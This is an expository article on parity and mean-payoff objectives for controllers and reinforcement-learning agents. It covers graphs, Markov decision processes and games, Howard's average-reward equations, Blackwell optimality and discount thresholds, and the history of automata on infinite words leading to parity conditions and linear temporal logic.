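# Parity and mean-payoff objectives as specifications of long-run behaviour for controllers and learning agents

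## Infinite runs, parity and mean payoff

Parity and mean-payoff objectives are two standard ways to specify the behaviour of a system that has no planned end. A parity objective is a yes-or-no condition on the events that keep recurring, for example that a robot keeps returning to its inspection station. A mean-payoff objective scores the system by the long-run average of its rewards. Parity comes from automata theory and mean payoff from operations research. Researchers now use both to construct controllers automatically and to train reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

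Many tasks end, such as a game of tic-tac-toe or a trip through a maze, and the obvious approach is to score each attempt once it is over. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these episodic tasks with continuing ones, like autonomous monitoring or industrial process control, where the agent has a single uninterrupted lifetime. Web servers, patrol robots and power grid controllers also perform continuing tasks. The computer that controls a nuclear reactor, the example in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, is likewise meant to keep running rather than finish and output a result.

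Engineers eventually switch these machines off, but the shutdown date is not part of the task, and a controller optimised for a known last day could skip the maintenance just before it. The usual idealisation is to treat the run as infinite and ask what is true of the whole sequence.

### Graphs, decision processes and games

The simplest model is a finite directed graph. Its vertices are the system's states and its edges are the possible moves. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so the system never gets stuck. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that follows the edges.

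The running example is a robot with two states, a workshop A and an inspection station B. From A, the robot can stay, which earns 1, or move to B, which earns 0. From B, it can only return to A, which also earns 0. The owner wants the robot to earn as much as possible per step and to keep returning to B.

In this graph the robot controls every move. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds chance. When the agent picks an action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability T(s, a, s′). Suppose the door between A and B jams with probability 1/10 on each attempt, independently, and leaves the robot in A. A robot that keeps trying will reach B infinitely often with probability 1. A run on which the door jams every time is possible, but its probability is zero.

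A game on a graph replaces chance with an opponent. Some states belong to the controller and the others to its environment, and whoever owns the current state chooses the next edge. The resulting run is called a play. If an adversary operates the door, it can hold the door shut forever, so the robot cannot guarantee even one visit to B. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes this adversarial environment as a model of the worst case. The model suits a designer who wants a guarantee against everything the environment might do, including behaviour that cannot be assigned a probability.

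### Strategies and memory

A strategy, which the learning literature calls a policy, maps each finite history to the next action, or to a probability distribution over actions if the strategy may randomise. In a game, a starting state and non-random strategies for the controller and the environment determine exactly one play. The controller's strategy is winning if every play consistent with it satisfies the objective. In an MDP, a strategy determines a probability distribution over runs, and the agent tries to maximise either the probability of satisfying a condition or the expected value of a payoff.

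Histories grow without bound, so a general strategy is an infinite object. A positional strategy depends only on the current state, so it is a finite lookup table. The robot has a choice only in A, so it has only two positional strategies without randomness. It can stay in A forever, or it can leave A every time and alternate between the two places.

Finite-memory strategies lie between these extremes. The standard representation is a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state, a function that updates the memory after each move, and a function that picks the next action from the memory state and the current state of the system. Randour's example is a central state with two neighbours, where the controller must visit both neighbours infinitely often. A deterministic positional strategy fails because it always picks the same neighbour. One bit of memory,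 recording which neighbour came last, is enough. A controller without memory that tosses a coin at every return to the centre also succeeds with probability 1, though not on every possible run.

### Parity objectives

A parity objective starts from a priority function p, which assigns a whole number to each state. For a run ρ, let Inf(ρ) be the set of states that ρ visits infinitely often. An infinite run through finitely many states has to revisit at least one of them forever, so Inf(ρ) is never empty. The run satisfies the parity objective if

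max { p(s) : s ∈ Inf(ρ) } is even.

A state that the run visits a million times and then never again does not affect whether the run satisfies the parity objective. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, illustrate the definition with two sequences of priorities. In 1 2 4 7 5 7 5 3 6 3 6 3 6 …, only 3 and 6 recur forever. The larger, 6, is even, so the run satisfies the objective. The early 7s don't affect the result because they stop. In 2 2 2 4 1 7 5 3 3 3 …, only 3 recurs forever, and it is odd, so the run fails.

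The highest recurring priority is the limsup of the sequence of priorities. Let M(n) be the highest priority that occurs at step n or later. Dropping early terms can never raise a maximum, so M(0) ≥ M(1) ≥ M(2) and so on. These values are whole numbers from a finite list, so they eventually stop falling, and the limsup is defined as the value at which they settle. This value is also the highest recurring priority, because once the run has left the states outside Inf(ρ) for good, it visits only recurring states and visits each of them again. The same argument with minima shows that the lowest recurring priority is the liminf. In the first sequence above, the limsup is 6 and the liminf is 3.

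That difference matters because papers use different conventions. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018), in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, require the lowest recurring priority to be even, so that first sequence fails under their rule. Kazemi and colleagues describe parity automata in which the highest recurring priority must be odd. The choice makes no substantive difference, because priorities can be converted from one convention to another. If d is the largest priority, replacing each p by 2d − p reverses the order and keeps even numbers even, while adding 1 to every priority swaps even and odd. But readers still have to check which convention each paper uses.

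With only priorities 1 and 2, the parity objective reduces to a Büchi objective, which requires some state with priority 2 to recur forever. With only 2 and 3, it becomes a co-Büchi objective, which requires states with priority 3 to eventually stop appearing. Longer lists of priorities can express ranked exceptions. For example, a specification for a power controller might assign priority 2 to normal delivery, 3 to an overload alarm, 4 to a full safety reset and 1 to everything else. A run then satisfies the objective if resets recur forever, or if resets and alarms both eventually stop and normal delivery recurs forever. The run fails if alarms recur forever but there are only finitely many resets.

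Adding 1 to every priority turns a parity objective into its exact opposite. So in a game where the controller has a parity objective, the environment's objective, which is to make the controller fail, is also a parity objective. Büchi objectives lack this symmetry, since the opposite of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective.

For the robot, A has priority 1 and B has priority 2, which makes its requirement a Büchi objective. If the robot stays in A forever, the highest recurring priority is 1 and the run fails. If it alternates between A and B, or visits B only once every million steps, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the run satisfies the objective.

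### Mean payoff

Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the rewards along a run. The mean payoff of the run is

MP = lim inf (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n as n → ∞,

where the liminf is the largest number that the running average eventually stays above, up to any small error. The learning literature calls this quantity average reward or limit-average. A threshold turns it into a yes-or-no objective: the controller wins if the mean payoff is at least some fixed number θ.

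The robot that stays in A collects 1, 1, 1, … and has the highest possible mean payoff, 1, while the robot that alternates collects 0, 0, 0, … and has the lowest, 0. Mean payoff therefore ranks the robot's two positional strategies in the opposite order from parity, and doing well on both objectives takes memory. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski proved in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* that games combining the two can require infinite memory.

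The definition has a liminf where one might expect an ordinary limit, because the running average need not settle down. The robot itself can produce a run on which it never does. Let it stay in A for 1 step, spend 2 steps on a round trip to B, stay in A for 4 steps, spend 8 steps on four round trips, stay for 16, and so on. The rewards form alternating blocks of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …

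| Steps so far | Reward so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

Each block is one step longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it is always long enough to move the average back. At the end of every block of 0s, the robot has taken 4ᵐ − 1 steps for some m and has earned (4ᵐ − 1)/3, an average of exactly 1/3. At the end of the next block of 1s, it has earned (4ᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/3 in 2·4ᵐ − 1 steps, and this ratio tends to 2/3 as m grows. The average therefore swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever and has no limit.

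The liminf of this sequence is 1/3 and its limsup is 2/3. An owner who audits the robot at a late, unpredictable moment can count on an average of only about 1/3. The average keeps returning to about 2/3, but only at favourable moments. The liminf is therefore the sensible measure for a controller that must guarantee a level of performance.

The choice between liminf and limsup matters less often in practice than the example suggests. The robot needs infinite memory to produce the blocks, because it has to count to ever larger numbers. With finite memory and no randomness, some combination of position and memory state must eventually repeat. From then on the robot follows a fixed cycle, and the running average converges to the average over that cycle. Similarly, Kazemi and colleagues note that a finite MDP with bounded rewards has optimal memoryless strategies for which the average converges,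 so lim, liminf and limsup all give the same optimal value. The choice matters more when a controller must satisfy several mean-payoff requirements at once. *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean Payoff Games* gives different complexity bounds for the liminf and limsup versions of that problem when strategies may use infinite memory, but the two values coincide under finite memory.

A strategy in an MDP yields many possible runs, so a definition of its mean payoff must specify whether the expectation comes before or after the liminf. Kazemi and colleagues take the expected average over the first n steps and then the liminf as n grows. Taking the liminf on each run first and then the expectation can give a smaller value for an erratic strategy. The two orders agree for a positional strategy in a finite MDP, and since some positional strategy is optimal, the best achievable value is the same either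 way.

### Prefix independence

Unlike most other ways of scoring a run, parity and mean payoff are prefix-independent, which means that adding or removing any finite beginning leaves the verdict or score unchanged. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) calls such payoffs shift-invariant and lists both mean payoff and parity as examples.

Adding a finite beginning to a run does not change whether the run satisfies a parity objective, because it cannot change which states occur infinitely often. It does not change the mean payoff either. If we add k steps to the front of a run and all rewards are at most M in absolute value, the average over the k added steps and the first n original ones differs from the average over those n steps alone by at most 2kM/(n + k), which tends to 0 as n grows.

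Simpler objectives often depend on how a run begins. A single early visit to B permanently satisfies the reachability objective "visit B at least once" and permanently violates the safety objective "never enter B". Discounted reward also depends on the beginning. It adds up the rewards after multiplying each reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1, so the first steps have the most weight.

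One advantage of prefix independence is that the designer does not have to choose a time scale. Suppose the robot spends its first 100 steps on round trips to B and then stays in A forever. Its mean payoff is 1. Its average over a fixed horizon is 0.5 if the horizon is 200 steps and 0.9 if it is 1,000. Its discounted reward, as a fraction of what it would have earned by staying in A from the start, is γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.90 for γ = 0.999, about 0.37 for γ = 0.99, and less than 0.00003 for γ = 0.9. The description of the workshop gives no basis for choosing among these numbers. A designer who cares only about the long run can push γ towards 1, but how close it must be depends on the dynamics of the environment, which a learning agent does not know in advance.

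The same example shows the other attraction, which is that start-up behaviour has no effect on the verdict. A controller may need to calibrate its sensors, and a learning agent has to explore before it can do anything well. Under a prefix-independent objective neither pays for this, as long as the preliminaries end and do not trap the system somewhere bad. (The same indifference forgives any finite stretch of failure, however long.)

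Prefix independence also simplifies the analysis of games. If a strategy wins from some state, it also wins from every state it can lead to, because the earlier history doesn't affect the outcome. Bertrand and colleagues use this fact to merge positional winning strategies for separate starting states into one that wins from all of them.

Colcombet and Niwiński considered objectives for which one of the two players always has a positional winning strategy, on finite and infinite graphs with labelled edges. They proved that the prefix-independent objectives of this kind are exactly the parity objectives, up to a renaming of labels. Mean payoff is outside the class in their theorem because optimal play on infinite graphs can require infinite memory, as Randour notes, although positional strategies are enough on finite graphs. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (2026) extends Colcombet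 and Niwiński's analysis to graphs with labelled vertices.

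## Average reward in operations research, 1957 to 1969

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which two players choose actions, one pays the other a reward, and chance determines the next state. Every step has some chance of ending the game. If that chance is always q, the game survives t steps with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected total is a discounted reward with γ = 1 − q, and it is finite. In 1957 Dean Gillette set the stop probability to zero. The total then usually diverges, so it cannot distinguish a strategy that earns 1 per step from one that earns 2. Gillette instead scored a play by its average reward per step. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, trace the mean-payoff objective for these games to that work.

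Operations researchers had the same difficulty with a single decision-maker, since a firm that keeps replacing worn machines has no natural last day either. Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) gave a practical method for finding the policy with the best average reward. His *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964) listed maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control among the uses of a generalised version of the book's model.

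### Howard's equations

Fix a positional policy in an MDP. Let r(s) be its expected reward in state s, and P(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. Howard's method attaches two unknowns to each state. The gain g(s) is the long-run average reward of a run that starts in s. The bias h(s) measures the one-off advantage or disadvantage of starting there. They satisfy

g(s) = Σ P(s, s′) g(s′)

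g(s) + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) h(s′)

where both sums run over the next state s′. The gain equation holds because one step cannot change the long-run average that the agent should expect. The bias equation balances the books for a single step: the reward now, plus the expected advantage of the next state, equals one step's worth of average income plus the advantage of the current state.

Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, include a short proof that any solution has the right g. Treat r, g and h as vectors and P as a matrix, so that r = g + h − Ph and Pg = g. Adding up the expected rewards of the first n steps makes all the intermediate h terms cancel, which leaves

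expected total after n steps = n·g + h − Pⁿh.

The entries of Pⁿh are averages of the entries of h, so they stay bounded as n grows. Dividing the total by n therefore leaves only g in the limit. h can be read as the part of the total that does not grow with time.

The equations determine g completely but not h, since they still hold if the same constant is added to every h(s). Howard set one of the values of h to zero. The usual convention today is to choose h so that its long-run average is zero, and "bias" in the strict sense means this version.

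A machine with two states, working and broken, shows the equations in use. A working machine earns 10 a day and breaks overnight with probability 1/10. When it is broken, the owner can pay 1 a day for a cheap repair that succeeds with probability 1/10, or 12 a day for a thorough repair that succeeds with probability 9/10. Start with the policy that always chooses the cheap repair. The machine keeps passing between the two states, so both have the same gain g, and the bias equations are

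g + h(working) = 10 + 0.9 h(working) + 0.1 h(broken)

g + h(broken) = −1 + 0.1 h(working) + 0.9 h(broken).

Only the difference Δ = h(working) − h(broken) matters. The equations reduce to g = 10 − 0.1Δ and g = −1 + 0.1Δ, so g = 4.5 and Δ = 55. The machine spends half its days in each state, which confirms the gain, since (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. An owner who starts with a working machine expects to earn 55 more in total than one who starts with a broken machine. Their expected incomes differ by 11 on the first day and the gap shrinks by a fifth each day, so the total difference is 11/(1 − 0.8) = 55.

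Howard's algorithm, policy iteration, uses these numbers to look for a better policy. For each action in the broken state, it adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, measured relative to staying broken. The cheap repair scores −1 + 0.1 × 55 = 4.5 and the thorough repair scores −12 + 0.9 × 55 = 37.5, so the algorithm switches to the thorough repair. Solving the equations again for the new policy gives Δ = 22 and g = 7.8. The cheap repair now scores 1.2 and the thorough one 7.8, so the algorithm stops. Comparing immediate rewards alone would never select the thorough repair, because it costs more than a full day's income. In general, every round produces a better policy, and a finite MDP has only finitely many positional policies, so the algorithm must terminate.

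### When the starting state matters

An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other with positive probability. In a finite communicating MDP the best gain is the same from every start. An agent in an unfavourable place can keep trying to reach a better one until it succeeds, and the cost of the trip disappears from the average. (A poor policy can still have different gains from different states, for example by refusing to leave a bad one.) With a single number g, the conditions for an optimal policy shrink to one equation per state:

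g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) ].

If the MDP is not communicating, an action can permanently cut the agent off from the best region, so the agent first keeps only the actions with the highest expected gain at the next state, and then maximises the bracket above among those. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) give the corresponding equations for deterministic two-player games, where one player maximises the gain first and then the bracket, and the other minimises them in the same order. Every solution to these equations also has the correct gains, but the biases can vary between solutions.

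### Average reward as a limit of discounting

David Blackwell's paper "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962) connected Howard's discounted and undiscounted problems. In the abstract, reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell credited Howard with solving the discounted problem, called the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult", and proposed treating it as a limiting case.

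Let V(s, γ) be the discounted value of a positional policy from state s. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. At γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and at γ = 0.999 only about 1%. The exact relation to Howard's unknowns, with h in the zero-average convention, is

V(s, γ) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

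So (1 − γ)V(s, γ) tends to the gain as γ tends to 1. For the machine with thorough repairs, the gain is 7.8 and the bias from the working state is 2.2, so at γ = 0.99 the formula gives 7.8/0.01 + 2.2 = 782.2.

This covers one fixed policy, but the best policy may change with γ. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains Blackwell's argument that the best policy can change only finitely often. The discounted value of a positional policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios either agree everywhere or cross finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many positional policies, so their ranking stays the same once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is now called Blackwell optimal.

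A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best gain, even among policies that use memory. For any sequence of bounded rewards, the liminf of the running average is at most the liminf of (1 − γ) times the discounted sum as γ → 1. No policy earns more discounted reward than the Blackwell-optimal one when γ is near 1, so none earns more average reward either. In every finite MDP, (1 − γ) times the best discounted value therefore tends to the best gain as γ → 1.

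"Close enough to 1" depends on the problem. Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. *Take* pays 10 now and then 1 per step. *Wait* pays 0 now and then 2 per step. Their discounted values are

Take: 10 + γ/(1 − γ)

Wait: 2γ/(1 − γ).

Wait is better exactly when γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 10, or γ > 10/11 (about 0.909). An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses Take and gets half the long-run rate available to it. If Take gives an immediate reward of M instead of 10, the threshold is M/(M + 1). An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore chooses correctly for M = 10 but wrongly for M = 100, and for any γ below 1, a large enough M produces the wrong choice. A designer who uses discounting in place of average reward therefore needs some idea of how large the rewards are.

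### Finite losses and how to count them

Average reward has the opposite weakness. Add a third option, *Waste*, which loses 1,000,000 now and then pays 2 per step.

| Option | Reward now | Reward per later step | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Waste | −1,000,000 | 2 | 2 | −1,000,002 |

Because mean payoff is prefix-independent, Wait and Waste have the same gain, and an agent that maximises only average reward may pick either.

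Bias optimality breaks such ties by requiring a policy to have the largest gain and, among the policies with that gain, the largest bias. Wait's bias is higher than Waste's by exactly the million that Waste throws away. Blackwell optimality also selects Wait here, because Wait has the higher discounted value at every γ.

Policies whose rewards add up to the same total at different times still have the same bias. A single reward of 1, with zeros otherwise, has gain 0 and bias 1 whether it arrives now or one step later. Its discounted value is 1 if it arrives now and γ if it arrives a step later, so a Blackwell-optimal policy takes it now. In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria between gain and Blackwell optimality, each comparing one more term of the expansion of V(s, γ). Gaubert and colleagues credit him with proving that, in an MDP with n states, comparing n − 2 terms beyond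 the bias is always enough to reach Blackwell optimality. Gaubert and colleagues also proved that far fewer terms are enough in deterministic games with moderate rewards, on the order of √(n log W) if the rewards are integers of absolute value at most W.

Bias and Blackwell optimality rule out careless behaviour only among policies with equal gain. Under both criteria, a higher gain still justifies any finite loss of reward. If Waste earned a reward of 2.01 per later step, it would be the unique Blackwell-optimal choice, although its total reward would take 100 million steps to catch up with Wait's. An owner who expects to run the machine for ten years should not want that policy, but neither criterion rules it out.

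### Two players

Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman extended Blackwell's argument to games in 1969. They considered stochastic games with perfect information, in which only one player chooses the action in each state. Once both players fix positional strategies, only chance remains, and the discounted value is again a ratio of polynomials in γ. For each γ, Shapley's results guarantee an optimal pair of deterministic positional strategies. There are finitely many such pairs, so some pair remains optimal for all γ close enough to 1, and that pair is also optimal for mean payoff. Algorithms for mean-payoff games rely on the fact that both players can play optimally without memory.

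The argument fails when the players move simultaneously. In the "big match", from Gillette's paper, one player secretly picks 0 or 1 each day and the other tries to predict the pick, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The first time the predictor says 1, that day's score repeats forever. With discounting, the predictor's best strategy is to say 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) each day, which guarantees an average of 1/2. This probability changes continuously with γ, so there is no finite list of strategies to compare. As γ approaches 1, the probability approaches 0, and a predictor who never says 1 scores 0 against an opponent who always picks 1. No other positional strategy works, because a predictor who says 1 with a fixed positive probability will eventually say it against an opponent who always picks 0, and then score 0 forever. Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed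 in 1968 that the predictor can still get arbitrarily close to 1/2, but only by using the history of play.

### How close to 1 the discount has to be

Blackwell's theorem suggests that one can maximise average reward by picking a large enough γ and running an algorithm for discounted problems. Grand-Clément and Petrik, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), made this a general method by deriving a large enough γ for any finite MDP, with no assumption about how its states connect. The drawback is that the required γ can be very close to 1.

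Deterministic games are relatively easy to handle if only mean payoff matters. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that the discount factor γ is high enough if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³, where n is the number of states and W is the maximum size of a reward. For 100 states and rewards up to 10, this threshold is 80 million.

Boros and colleagues proved in *On discounted approximations of undiscounted stochastic games and Markov decision processes* (2013) that even a single random state can push the required discount factor γ exponentially close to 1, with only one player and with rewards and probabilities of moderate size. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the construction in that paper has a number of states proportional to n, and 1 − γ is about 2 to the power −n/3, up to a small polynomial factor.

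A simpler construction by Allamigeon and colleagues uses a chain of random states to show more clearly why this happens. One version, with costs converted to rewards, has eleven states. In the starting state the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or attempt a climb, for a reward of −1. It must pass ten steps in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends it back to the start. At the top it earns 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying will succeed with probability 1, so its gain is 1, compared with 0 for waiting. But a single attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so trying is worthwhile under discounting only if 1 − γ is below about 10⁻¹⁰. The agent needs 10 billion attempts on average to reach the top, each with a reward of −1, so here too the policy with the best gain may not be the one the owner wanted.

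Upper bounds show that matters cannot get very much worse than this. Suppose that the rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and that all transition probabilities are fractions with common denominator D. Gaubert and colleagues showed that discounting is safe once log(1/(1 − γ)) exceeds a quantity of order n(1 + log D) + log W, where earlier bounds had grown with n². Allamigeon and colleagues then sharpened the estimate, and also corrected a separate bound in the 2025 paper that rested on a misstated theorem from number theory. By their result, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if

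(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / (4 W Dⁿ⁻¹ B),

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down. For the eleven-state climb this guarantee needs 1 − γ to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, some four thousand times smaller than the true threshold. The factor Dⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable, because it appears in the climb as well. Whether B is necessary remains open.

Standard algorithms are slow when γ is this close to 1. For a known model, their running time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and Gaubert and colleagues cite methods for unknown models whose complexity grows with the cube of that quantity. At 1 − γ = 10⁻¹⁰, these factors are 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem for games with a fixed number of random states by combining a suitable discount with a solver whose number of operations does not depend on γ. However, their method needs the full model, and calculating the safe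 values of γ given above also requires n, W and D.

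## From automata on infinite words to the parity condition, 1962 to 1991

The parity condition grew out of a problem about circuits that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. He asked for a method that takes a logical specification and either constructs a circuit that meets it or shows that no such circuit exists. The circuit receives an endless stream of inputs and must produce an output as each one arrives, so an output can depend on past inputs but not on future ones. The specification must hold for every input stream.

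In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner gives the example of an arbiter that shares a communication bus between two clients. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and must never grant the bus to both clients at once. One correct circuit ignores the requests and grants the bus to the two clients in turn.

A specification can be consistent even though no circuit can implement it. Suppose each output must be 1 exactly when the next input is 1. Every input stream has a matching output stream, but no circuit can produce it, because each output depends on an input that has not yet arrived. Pnueli (2006) recounts in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* that researchers who took up synthesis around 1981 treated a specification as implementable if some behaviour satisfied it. This test is adequate only if the environment cooperates.

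By then J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber had solved Church's problem by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. They published the solution in 1969, two years after a technical report with the same result. In each round the environment picks an input and the circuit responds with an output, and the circuit wins if the completed play satisfies the specification. *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (Büchi and Landweber, 1967) proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. Their algorithm finds the winner and constructs the automaton. If the environment wins, no circuit can meet the specification.

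Büchi and Landweber wrote specifications in S1S, a logic that quantifies over time steps and sets of time steps. To turn such a formula into a game on a finite graph, they needed a finite automaton on infinite words to track how the play stands with respect to the formula.

### Büchi automata

Büchi had introduced these automata in 1962 to settle decidability questions in logic. An infinite word is an endless sequence of letters from a finite alphabet. For the arbiter, each letter lists the signals that are on at one step. The automaton has finitely many states and moves to a next state with each letter. Büchi's condition requires it to pass through some marked state infinitely often, since an infinite word has no last letter and therefore leaves no final state to check.

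A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each state and letter. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts a word if at least one of the possible state sequences meets the condition. The two kinds recognise the same properties on finite words but not on infinite ones. Prakash (2025), in *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*, shows this with the classical example of words over the letters a and b that contain only finitely many a's.

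A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for "eventually only b" needs two states. In the first, it can read any letter. On any b, it may move to the second, marked state, where it can read only b's. If the a's stop, moving after the last a gives an accepting sequence. If they never stop, any sequence that moves to the marked state later reaches an a that the automaton cannot read.

No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property. Suppose one did. It accepts bbb…, so it reaches a marked state after some number n₁ of b's. It also accepts the word that starts with those n₁ b's, continues with one a, and then has only b's, so it reaches a marked state again some n₂ b's after the a. Inserting another a at that point and repeating the argument gives a word with blocks of n₁, n₂, n₃, … b's and a single a between neighbouring blocks. A deterministic automaton's run on a prefix does not depend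 on what follows, so the automaton passes through marked states infinitely often on this word and accepts it. But the word contains infinitely many a's, so the automaton should have rejected it.

The argument does not apply to the nondeterministic automaton, because that automaton moves to the marked state by guessing that the rest of the word contains no a. In a game, guessing does not help, since the environment can wait for the move and then play an a. Büchi and Landweber therefore needed a deterministic automaton.

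### Muller, Rabin and Streett conditions

The solution was to keep the automaton deterministic and give it a more expressive acceptance condition. Under David Muller's 1963 condition, the designer lists sets of states, and the automaton accepts a word if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list. For "eventually only b", two states are enough, one for each possible last letter, and the only set on the list is the one containing just the b state.

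Robert McNaughton proved in 1966 that every nondeterministic Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic Muller automaton. Buchi and Landweber called this the "fundamental lemma" of the subject, and it supplied the deterministic automaton for their game. The properties that these automata recognise are the omega-regular ones. (Some long-run requirements, including most mean-payoff thresholds, are not omega-regular.)

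Muller's lists can become very long, because n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Michael Rabin's condition uses pairs of sets (E, F) instead. A word passes if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often. Robert Streett's condition is the negation of Rabin's. For every pair, if the automaton visits F infinitely often, it must also visit E infinitely often. It suits fairness requirements, such as that every client who makes requests infinitely often is served infinitely often.

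Parity is the special case of Rabin's condition in which the sets are nested, E₁ ⊂ F₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Eₖ ⊂ Fₖ. A single number for each state, its priority, then replaces all the pairs. States outside every set get priority 1, and priorities rise as the sets shrink. States in Fₖ but not Eₖ get 2, states in Eₖ but not Fₖ₋₁ get 3, and states in E₁ get 2k + 1. If the highest recurring priority is even, the automaton visits some Fᵢ infinitely often and the corresponding Eᵢ only finitely often, as Rabin's condition requires.

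This looks like a severe restriction, but Mostowski showed in 1984 that parity automata are as expressive as Rabin and Muller automata. A device that Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington introduced in 1982, the latest appearance record, gives a concrete way to replace any Muller list by priorities:

1. Alongside the deterministic Muller automaton, keep a list of its n states, ordered by how recently each one occurred.
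2. At every step, move the current state to the front, and note the position k from which it came.
3. Look up the set formed by the first k entries. Issue priority 2k if it is on Muller's list and 2k − 1 if it is not.

States that stop recurring move to the back of the order. If m states recur forever, they eventually fill the first m positions, and from then on no state moves up from beyond position m. The state in position m must eventually recur, and when it does, the first m entries are exactly the recurring set. The highest recurring priority is therefore 2m if that set is on Muller's list and 2m − 1 if it is not. The new automaton has to store the order, and n states have n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten states.

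### What parity adds

Two properties of parity make the translation worthwhile. One is that deterministic parity automata can be complemented without new states, since adding 1 to every priority makes the automaton accept exactly the words it previously rejected. This fails for nondeterministic automata because a single word can have both accepting and rejecting runs.

The other property is that in every parity game, one of the players has a positional winning strategy. E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved this in 1991, even for infinite graphs. In a Rabin game, a controller that can win also needs no memory, but Finkbeiner notes that the environment may need an exponential amount. In a Streett game, the roles are reversed.

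| Condition | Opposite condition | Do deterministic automata recognise every omega-regular property? | Can the controller always do without memory? | Can the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | co-Büchi | no | yes | yes |
| Muller | Muller | yes | no | no |
| Rabin | Streett | yes | yes | no |
| Streett | Rabin | yes | no | yes |
| Parity | parity | yes | yes | yes |

Translating to parity moves the memory from the strategy into the graph. The controller described earlier, which must visit both neighbours of a central state infinitely often, has a Streett condition with two pairs and needs one bit of memory. A parity automaton for the same requirement has to store that bit in its own states.

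Emerson and Jutla were working on a problem in logic rather than on circuits. Rabin had proved in 1969 that S2S, the counterpart of S1S for infinite trees, is decidable. The hardest step of his proof was to construct, for every automaton on infinite trees, another that accepts exactly the trees the first rejects. Ohlmann (2021), in *Monotonic graphs for Parity and Mean-Payoff games*, calls the proof notoriously difficult and says that simplifying it was an important challenge for several decades.

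Games make it manageable to construct a second automaton that accepts exactly the trees the first rejects. One player, Automaton, chooses transitions to try to show that the first automaton accepts the tree. The other, Pathfinder, tries to choose a branch on which the acceptance condition fails. If the first automaton rejects the tree, Pathfinder has a winning strategy. With a parity condition, this strategy needs no memory, so it can be written as a finite label at each node of the tree, and the second automaton can guess and check the labels. Rabin's condition would not have been enough, because it guarantees a memoryless winning strategy only for Automaton, and this construction needs one for Pathfinder.

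### Linear temporal logic

The logic that most engineers use for such specifications came from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) considered operating systems and other programs for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". He singled out two kinds of requirement: invariance, where something holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one event always leads to another. His main example of eventuality is an operating system that grants every request.

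In its present form, linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from basic propositions with "and", "not", a "next step" operator and an "until" operator. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step. So GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and FG φ means that φ holds at every step from some point on. For example, "eventually only b" is written FG b.

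Let r stand for a request and g for a grant. The specification "if requests recur forever, grants recur forever" is then

GF r → GF g.

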